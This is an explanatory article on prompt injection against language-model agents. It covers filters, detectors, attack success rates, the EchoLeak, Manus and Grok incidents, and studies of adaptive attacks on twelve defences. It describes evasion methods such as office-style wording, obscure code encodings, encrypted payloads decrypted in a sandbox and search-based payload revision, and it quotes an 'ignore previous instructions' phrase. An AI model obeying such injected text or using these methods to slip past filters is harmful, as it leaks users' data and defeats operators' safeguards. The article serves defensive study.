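# How attackers get past prompt-injection filters, and why defenders aim to lower the odds of success

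## Prompt injection, filters and success rates

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that predicts text one small piece at a time. The attacker supplies text that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The name dates from 2022, when most such software could do little more than write replies. Many systems are now agents, which use tools to do things like send email or run code, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can leak files or spend money. Defenders screen incoming text for attacks, train models to ignore them, restrict what agents can do and ask people to approve risky steps. They mostly compare these measures by a single, easily misread number, the attack success rate.

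### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into one sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this single stream as all the model has to work from. Developers divide it with role tags, short markers that label a stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser. The developer's text outranks the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions to follow.

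Nothing in the model enforces that rank. The tags are part of the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the model has only learned in training to give them weight. A programmer can send a database a command and a piece of data separately, and the database engine will then never execute the data. As David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, a language model has no such separation and only predicts the "next token" from the text so far. Ye and colleagues examined the internal states of several models and found that a passage's style had more influence than its tag on which role the model assigned to it. A model can therefore give some of a user's authority to a sentence on a web page that reads like a user's request.

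*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with an example from recruitment software. An employer asks a model to summarize a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The employer's prompt is trusted, but the CV that follows it is untrusted because the candidate wrote it. If the candidate adds a line telling the model to call him the best fit for the job, the model may do so. That line is the payload, the text that carries the attacker's instructions.

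### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The candidate has carried out an indirect prompt injection by placing the payload in material that the system reads, without ever having access to the system itself. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to drop the shop's rules. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the person prompting the model was its user. The change matters because the user, previously the suspected attacker, is now a victim of the attack. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, notes that an indirect injection can override the user's own request as well as the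 developer's instructions.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often use the names interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, set out to correct this. He defines a jailbreak as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack that depends on an application joining trusted text to untrusted text (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). A jailbreaker typically wants something that the model's developer forbids everyone. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and is an attack only because of where it came from, so a filter that looks for harmful content would miss it. The boundary is not always clear, since Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's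 message imitates a more privileged role.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the morning's email and answer anything urgent, and one message carries a payload. Before the message reaches the model, a signature-based filter can compare it with a stored list of known attack phrases or patterns and block it if it matches. A detector, which is a model trained on past attacks and harmless texts, can also check the message at this point and label it by its resemblance to those examples. Some products use both. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected web pages from a working browser agent that combined a trained classifier with 25 written patterns.

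If the payload gets through, it still has to work on the assistant's own model. Developers train models to put instructions from the developer and user above anything in outside material, and they can mark where that material begins and ends. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model trained like this might resist an attack. It may identify the text as coming from a tool and treat it as data however the attacker phrased it, or it may match the request to an attack in its training data. Matching fails on unfamiliar attacks for much the same reason that a phrase list does, and Ye and colleagues think current models rely largely on it.

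If a model adopts the attacker's instruction, it will propose an action, such as sending a file to a stranger. Ordinary program code can still block that action. For example, an assistant without permission to write to addresses outside the company cannot send the file there, whatever text it has read. The system can also ask a person to approve the action. These controls matter most in high-risk flows, the chains of steps in which untrusted text can lead to a damaging or irreversible action. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called the residual risk.

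A separate detector can be useful even when the assistant's model already recognises many attacks, because a model can still follow an injection that it is able to recognise. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify web pages and, in separate runs, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. Recognising an attack protects the user only if some part of the system acts on it, and a separate detector can block the page before the assistant starts work.

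### A rule that blocks one phrase

Signatures come from older security software. Antivirus companies extracted distinctive byte sequences from captured malicious programs and searched customers' files for them, and intrusion detection systems compared network traffic with similar lists. The method works against attackers who reuse their tools, which they have reason to do because rewriting a program without breaking it takes some work. Prompt injections are easier to change, since an attacker can reword an English sentence with almost no effort.

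Take a recruiter's filter with a single rule: block any document that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Three documents arrive.

| Document | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A CV that contains the phrase and asks for a favourable rating | Blocks it | Attack caught |
| A CV that makes the same request in other words | Lets it through | False negative |
| A security article, attached as a writing sample, that quotes the phrase | Blocks it | False positive |

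A false negative is an attack that the filter misses. A false positive is a harmless text that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The recruiter could add more phrases to the list, but each one covers only one more wording and could block more harmless documents. The UK centre advises against phrase lists for this reason.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a much longer list of patterns, the rules in his own open-source tool, on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic collections. He had not used any of these collections to design the tool. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, and between 35% and 45% of those whose embedded instruction contained no such wording. The lower result is the more believable of the two, because an author testing his own tool has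 some incentive to make it look good.

A detector copes better with rewording because it doesn't look for fixed phrases. It scores each text, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. According to Munirathinam, detectors tend to flag honest questions about prompt injection because they use similar vocabulary to attacks. He had a similar problem when he made pattern matching tolerant of synonyms. On one public test, it found many attacks that the plain rules had missed, but on 339 harmless texts full of attack-like vocabulary, it raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

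When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can stop far more harmless pages than attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML, the code in which web pages are written. Its accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and clean pages implies that it caught about 98% of the attacks. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, ten of which carry an injection. The detector would probably catch all ten, but it would also stop about 135 harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 14.32% of harmless HTML pages, which would be more than 1,400 in this example. The small detector's false-alarm rate may be higher for other users, since its training and test pages came from the same collection.

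### Reading an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached. Counting attacks can give a completely different result from counting scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public red-teaming competition. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the final reply. They made 271,588 tries, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% of all tries, 12.8% of submitted entries, and 100% if measured as the share of models broken at least once.

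Many other studies count goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, whose examples are jailbreaks, point out that the name "attack success rate" misleads, because the figure usually gives the share of goals that attackers met and not the share of attacks that worked. A study that allows many tries per goal and counts the goal as met if any one of them works will report a higher rate than a study that allows one. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

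1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 independent tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. One experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed allowed that many tries. The researchers who ran it had compared their result with a rival method's result from a single try and concluded that their own method was more effective.

Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models give success rates for more than one number of tries, so we can check the formula against them. The figures for Opus 4.5, in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Opus 5, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with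 the model. The oldest figures come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024.

| Model and test | One try | Tries allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
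| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The measured rates climb steeply, but the formula overestimates them in every row, probably because p differs between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of tries in half the scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average success rate for one try is 5%. Ten tries succeed in about 33% of scenarios and a hundred tries in 50%, and further tries don't raise the rate. The risk from a persistent attacker therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from a single-try average. That average also hides which scenarios are vulnerable. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's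 files, and a single percentage gave them equal weight.

Measured success rates for attacks on Opus 4.5 vary widely with the method of testing. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. On the Gray Swan benchmark in the table, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred tries succeeded 63% of the time. The competition rate counts every participant's failed experiments, whereas the benchmark started with attacks that were already strong.

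Success rates also depend on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded in a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that all 200 tries failed in a restricted coding environment. Developers do not publish comparable figures that would let buyers account for such differences. In a later comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four settings, some with repeated tries, while OpenAI gave one score for one setting, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark of July 2026, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

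The success rate also depends on what the attackers knew. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their payload, knew which action they had to trigger and saw which tools the agent had used. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn of conversation. Knowledge of the defence can matter even more. One of Munirathinam's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker took its scoring table into account. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

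Static tests use a fixed set of attacks written in advance, so a defence can do well on them just because its makers have seen those attacks or similar ones. An adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack. In CAISI's experiment, the most effective standard attack from AgentDojo, a public test suite, hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had not used while writing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

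Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026 with much newer models. They took injections that people had planted on real websites and tried them unchanged against seven models on 1,024 tasks. These injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker that revised each injection after every failure, with up to 64 tries per task, succeeded on between 30.66% and 95.41%. Revision alone may not account for the whole rise, because the automated attacker also had more tries. The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven models, the automated attacker corrupted the agent's answer in 40.57% of the tasks with that goal. It succeeded in 7.90% of the tasks where the goal was to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message.

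## Three products whose filters missed the attack

Filters have failed in working products as well as in tests. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to show why. They involve Microsoft 365 Copilot (an office assistant), Manus (an agent that can read its user's email and run code) and Grok (the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI). The people who found the flaws all work for firms that sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their accounts are also the most detailed.

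### An ordinary email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and giving these to a language model along with the question. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve. Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found that one such email could make Copilot leak company data to the sender. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, and didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

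Microsoft had put a detector in front of the model to block injections. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that his team got past it with an email that addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, while attackers can choose any topic, tone or language. The email probably looked more like office correspondence than an attack to a detector trained on such collections.

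More training data would help only up to a point. Plenty of honest emails ask the recipient to look something up and pass it on, and to a human reader this one would have been at worst a suspicious request. It became an attack because a model with access to internal documents read it and followed its instructions. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside it. An email's wording doesn't have to reveal this, and he considers detecting such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

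The attacker still had to get the stolen data out past two more safeguards. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the code that did this recognised only some of the ways a link can be written, and the browser accepted the others. The browser could also contact only sites on an approved list, but a Microsoft service on that list would forward requests to unlisted addresses.

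According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved from email, stored documents and Teams chats. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the score listed in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although both records describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

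EchoLeak was discovered in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the flaw became public, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft said that customers needed to do nothing and that it knew of no attack on a customer, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The repair did not end attacks of this type on Copilot. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentioned that researchers had just made Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox.

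### A script in an email to Manus

Manus users can connect the agent to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs tested that connection. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction, but Manus recognised it as malicious and told the user.

This did not reassure Salt Labs, which wrote that Manus "wasn't treating the email as passive data." In its view, Manus had started to follow the instruction, and a security mechanism interrupted it only because the action looked dangerous. If so, Manus had no general rule against obeying emails and was safe only from attacks that the mechanism could recognise.

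The researchers then tried disguised instructions. After trying methods that included a common encoding, they succeeded with a rarely used way of writing JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Manus appears to have been trying to decode the text to display it, but decoding this kind of text meant running it, so Manus ran the researchers' script on its server. It warned the user only after the script had run.

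The script was a harmless one-line test, and TechRadar mentions no stolen data. An attacker who can run code inside an agent's working environment can try to reach anything that environment has access to, which might include connected accounts. Salt Labs' published test showed only that the code ran, so how far an attacker would have got is unknown. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and say it "has since been resolved".

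### Encrypted instructions on a page that Grok summarised

The security firm Adversa AI reports in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) that a user who asked Grok to summarise an attacker's web page could lose data to the attacker without any warning. The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Grok decrypted the instructions by running code in its sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. It then followed them and sent the user's data to an outside server.

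Adversa AI says the filters missed the attack because they classify text but do not execute it. A filter that scans the page finds a meaningless string of characters. The instructions become readable only after the page has been scanned, when Grok runs a program that outputs them. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), a Russian report on the work, adds that this output is not checked again. Adversa AI also believes that the model treats its own program's output as more trustworthy than the same words on a web page.

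Adversa AI tested Grok from the outside, so its account of the filter is an inference. It also gives no success rate for the same instructions in plain text, so its test doesn't show how much the encryption helped. But the results do fit its explanation. Xakep reports that about 40% of 20 tries since June succeeded and that most failures came from Grok's decryption mistakes, not from a filter detecting the attack. With so few tries, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. If decryption errors were the main obstacle, a model better at running code would be easier to attack this way.

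The attack stole the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the current conversation. The prompts can be the most sensitive of these, since people ask chatbots about their health and work. The researchers did not test whether the attack could also reach other conversations or Grok's stored memory.

Of the three flaws, only this one had no fix in the latest reports. Adversa AI reported it to xAI on 3 June 2026, and xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer, and the attack still worked on 19 August. A week later, Xakep reported that there was still no patch or temporary safeguard. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, declined to comment, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), which relays a report by The Register.

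Adversa AI also got encrypted instructions past the filters of Google's Gemini and made the model produce content it normally refuses. Gemini does not give its code interpreter direct access to outside websites, according to РБК-Украина, and this restriction prevented Adversa AI from stealing data the same way after the filters had failed. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa AI doesn't know whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

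### Two readers of the same text

In all three products, the filter and the model processed the same text differently. With Copilot, both could read every word of the email. The detector had to classify it by its resemblance to known attacks, while the model read it alongside an employee's question and internal documents, where it could act on a request for information. With Manus and Grok, the text was in a form that the filter did not decode but the agent did. The agent had a code interpreter and used it on a stranger's material.

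Security engineers knew this problem long before language models. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* examined intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic. Traffic travels in small packets that the receiving computer puts back together, and computers differ in how they handle overlapping or damaged packets. An attacker could therefore send packets that the monitor assembled into something harmless and the target assembled into an attack. Engineers could reduce the mismatch by making the monitor follow the target's rules, because those rules were written down. A language model has no such rules to copy, so nobody can predict how it will interpret a given paragraph without running it.

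Other filters have this weakness too. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six prominent detection systems in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* and found that disguised attacks could evade them, in some tests every time.

### What theory rules out

Vendors can patch each of these flaws, but two theoretical papers argue that a filter weaker than the model it guards cannot catch every attack. Both papers deal mainly with users who want forbidden content from a model, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. Their arguments about inputs still apply wherever a model will decode and obey text written by a stranger.

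*Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the model follows instructions well enough to carry out programs and apply reversible transformations, such as a cipher, on request. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose that a text contains a program whose output the model will treat as an instruction. To judge every such text correctly, a filter would have to determine what every program outputs, which the theorem rules out.

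Their second argument is about forbidden texts disguised by a reversible transformation. Someone who knows the transformation can recover the original text. A filter that has only the disguised text, and not the transformation, can't determine what the text stands for, since a harmless-looking text can be a forbidden one disguised by some transformation. The filter can either block everything or let some forbidden texts through. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can sometimes obtain forbidden content in pieces, each permissible by itself.

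Neither argument quite fits the Grok case. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but a real sandbox has a time limit, and a filter could run the same program for that long and check the result. The second argument applies only when the filter lacks the details of the transformation, but the page that Grok read included everything needed to decrypt the instructions. Grok's filter could have recovered them if someone had built it to do so, which would have taken a code interpreter and computing time.

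Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) address this question of resources in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Operators want filters to be fast and cheap to run, so a filter usually gets far less computation than the model behind it. The paper's argument about prompts relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles. A person can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a chosen number of steps that must happen one after another, so extra computers don't speed it up. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

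Suppose that a filter may spend one second on a prompt and the model may spend sixty. An attacker locks the instructions in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve. The model can open it and the filter cannot. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which an attacker can easily produce prompts of this kind that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. In symbols,

|P(filter flags an attack) − P(filter flags a harmless prompt)| ≤ ε,

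where ε is too small to matter. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of those harmless prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of the attacks. It could catch more only by blocking more harmless prompts at the same rate. A second result shows that filtering a model's output can be just as hard in some settings, again under cryptographic assumptions. The paper concludes that no filter outside the model can make it safe and that judgement has to be part of the model itself.

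The proof supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A model with enough computation to understand an attack may still obey it. Chen and colleagues found that models followed injections that the same models had flagged in a separate run. An operator could also give the filter as much computation as the model. That would remove the assumption behind the proof, but it would roughly double the computation needed to read each page, and the filter would need the same tools and as much time as the model.

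These results also concern what a determined attacker could do in the worst case. They show that undetectable attacks exist for certain models, but they don't estimate how often anyone uses one or how often one would work on a commercial model. Grok failed to decrypt a fairly simple package in many of its tries, and a long puzzle would give a model more chances to make a mistake. Filters can do much better than the formula suggests against attacks that people reuse, as the small detector that Chen and colleagues trained did in its test.

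Ordinary attackers may fail even against a system with no separate filter. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions not to disclose credentials or run code because of anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. The challenge was informal and had one target, and many entries may have been careless. Attacks on the same model often succeeded in the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat reported, so the 6,000 failures are weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would do in another setting. They do show that most people may be unable to break a system even when a proof establishes that some attack on it must exist.

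EchoLeak used no cryptography. Its email was in plain language, and even a detector with unlimited computing time would have had to decide whether an ordinary request was legitimate. The theorems show why filters can't keep up with disguised text, but not how well a filter could judge undisguised text if it also knew who sent it and what the model could access.

### Decoding before filtering

If attackers hide instructions in codes, defenders could undo the codes through a step called normalisation. Before the filter checks a text, a program replaces unusual characters with their standard equivalents, removes invisible ones and decodes any passage in a common encoding.

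Decoding common encodings is worthwhile because their rules are fixed and public, so the process is quick and reliable, and it takes the easiest disguises away from attackers. It matters more because language models can read many simple codes without help. Adversa AI points to earlier research in which models understood messages in basic ciphers without running any code. In such cases there is no program output for a later filter to examine, so the best place to catch the message is at the input. The Manus test suggests that defenders can push attackers toward obscure disguises, since Salt Labs had to look for one after its first attempts failed.

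That search also shows the first limit of a normaliser, which is that it undoes only the codes its developers thought of. A list of forbidden phrases has the same weakness. Attackers can also put one code inside another, so the operator has to decide how many layers to remove. Each additional decoder makes errors more likely, because harmless material such as a product key or a fragment of an image file can resemble encoded text.

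Decoding disguised text can also be dangerous. The text that Salt Labs sent to Manus was a working script, so a filter that decoded it the way the agent did would also have run the attacker's code. The filter would need its own sandbox. Encryption makes filtering harder still, because the filter has to find the key, work out the method and run the decryption within a time limit that the attacker can try to exceed. Ball and colleagues describe this situation.

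An operator might instead block every page that contains both encrypted text and a request to decrypt it. This would rarely inconvenience chatbot users, since few people need such a page summarised. It would cause more trouble for users of a programmer's assistant, because software projects routinely contain encrypted files and the code that decrypts them. Adversa AI advises inspecting such content more closely but never blocking it for that combination alone.

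A better option for encrypted instructions is to filter the output of every tool as well as every incoming page. Strong encryption forces the model to run a program to decrypt the instructions, and the program's output contains them in plain text, so the filter can read them whichever cipher the attacker chose. Adversa AI reports that its own product stopped the Grok attack in a coding agent as soon as the decoded text appeared. This is a vendor's account of one demonstration, and the product also tracks which material came from outside, so a text filter alone might do worse. Filtering the output would not have protected Manus, where running the script itself caused the harm.

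A filter that decodes text perfectly still has to interpret it correctly. An attacker who expects a check after decryption can encrypt a message that reads like everyday correspondence, which the filter could miss just as Microsoft's detector missed a similar email.

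## Twelve defences retested against attackers who adapt

The failures at Microsoft, Manus and xAI involved only three filters, which may not be typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences. Its fourteen authors include researchers from three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%.

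Ten of the twelve defences aim to stop prompt injection, and the other two aim to stop jailbreaks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of injections. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and a tool from Protect AI are detectors separate from the model. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the action probably came from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm.

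Nasr and colleagues left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. An injection is bound to fail against these designs in most of the study's scenarios, though the researchers add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

### How a search finds a new payload

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker tries candidate texts on the protected system, scores the results, revises the most promising candidates and tries again. If the only feedback is success or failure, the attacker can't tell which failures came closest and has to guess what to revise. A graded score, such as a detector's confidence score, provides that information. A drop from 99% to 80% marks progress even if the detector blocks both texts.

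The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or people. A gradient attack needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a program uses to calculate which token change would make the desired output more likely. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the candidates and is rewarded for those that score well, so it gets better at writing them. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of the best candidates and has a language model write variations on them, without training that model. People read the system's response and revise their attack.

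Gradient attacks come from research on image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it. Simple gradient programs find such changes far better than people do, and they broke many published defences. Many researchers then tried similar programs on language models, with less success. A program can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a word outright, and a small change of wording can alter the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable and used them against only one of the twelve defences. Withstanding a gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than it might seem.

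### The results

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences in the same way. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, in which an agent works with a user's email, files, chats or travel bookings and one item it reads contains a payload. Their evolutionary search made up to 800 tries at each scenario. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks, and the search reached 96%. When four detectors were tested protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of them and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

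The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
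| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI (some scenarios excluded) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The rise from 1% to 95% compares the best result against the static attack with a typical result against the adaptive one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting, only slightly fewer than with no defence. The adaptive search also had far more tries than the static attack, but it rarely needed them all. When it beat Spotlighting on this model, it took a median of 14 tries.

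The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have seen perfect results for every defence without learning whether any of them worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on newly released leading models by mid-2025, but that adaptive ones still succeed. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that the change was uneven.

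GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break it too, but they did not test this. They conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness to the underlying model. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't fit this conclusion well, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success from 75% to 47% of scenarios. However, the search ran only once per scenario, and results vary a lot between runs, so the true effect could be smaller.

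PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but it stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if operators set them to a tolerable false positive rate.

Data Sentinel and StruQ were tested separately, and both failed. Attackers using reinforcement learning made a model trained with StruQ print a phrase they had chosen in every case. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with accuracy above 80%, about the same as with no defence. These tests used different models and goals from the others, so Nasr and colleagues warn that the results are not comparable across all the defences.

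### What the attackers knew

After every try against a detector, the search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score, an advantage few real attackers have. An outsider who sends a payload to a stranger's email assistant may never learn what happened to it. The rates of 90% and more therefore apply to a well-informed attacker with a copy of the system to practise on. Nasr and colleagues chose this setup to test whether each defence could be broken, and left open how much effort that would take.

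However, the search often succeeded with less information. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of how MELON works, and in 95% with the published description and the code.

The human attackers knew even less. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but the organisers hid the models' names and did not say whether a defence was present. Nasr and colleagues report that participants still beat every challenge.

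People and the search program both attacked a selected subset of 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them might attack a scenario that the program attacked in a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

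The competition's success rates per submission are hard to interpret. With MELON on, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, but with Protect AI's detector on, the rate against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in reasoning mode, rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful payload, so people who had already won kept submitting shorter versions, and a few of them could raise the rate considerably.

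*PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences, criticises Nasr and colleagues for giving too little technical detail and no reproducible code, so outsiders can't easily check the exact percentages. Chen and colleagues wrote their own adaptive attacker and saw success rates rise steeply on newer models, which independently supports the general finding.

### Why detectors miss plausible business text

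Many of the payloads that got past the detectors read like routine office messages, as the email to Copilot did. They presented the harmful action as company policy or as a step required before the user's request. Companies often send real messages like these, so a detector that relies only on the text can't catch the false ones without also flagging many real ones.

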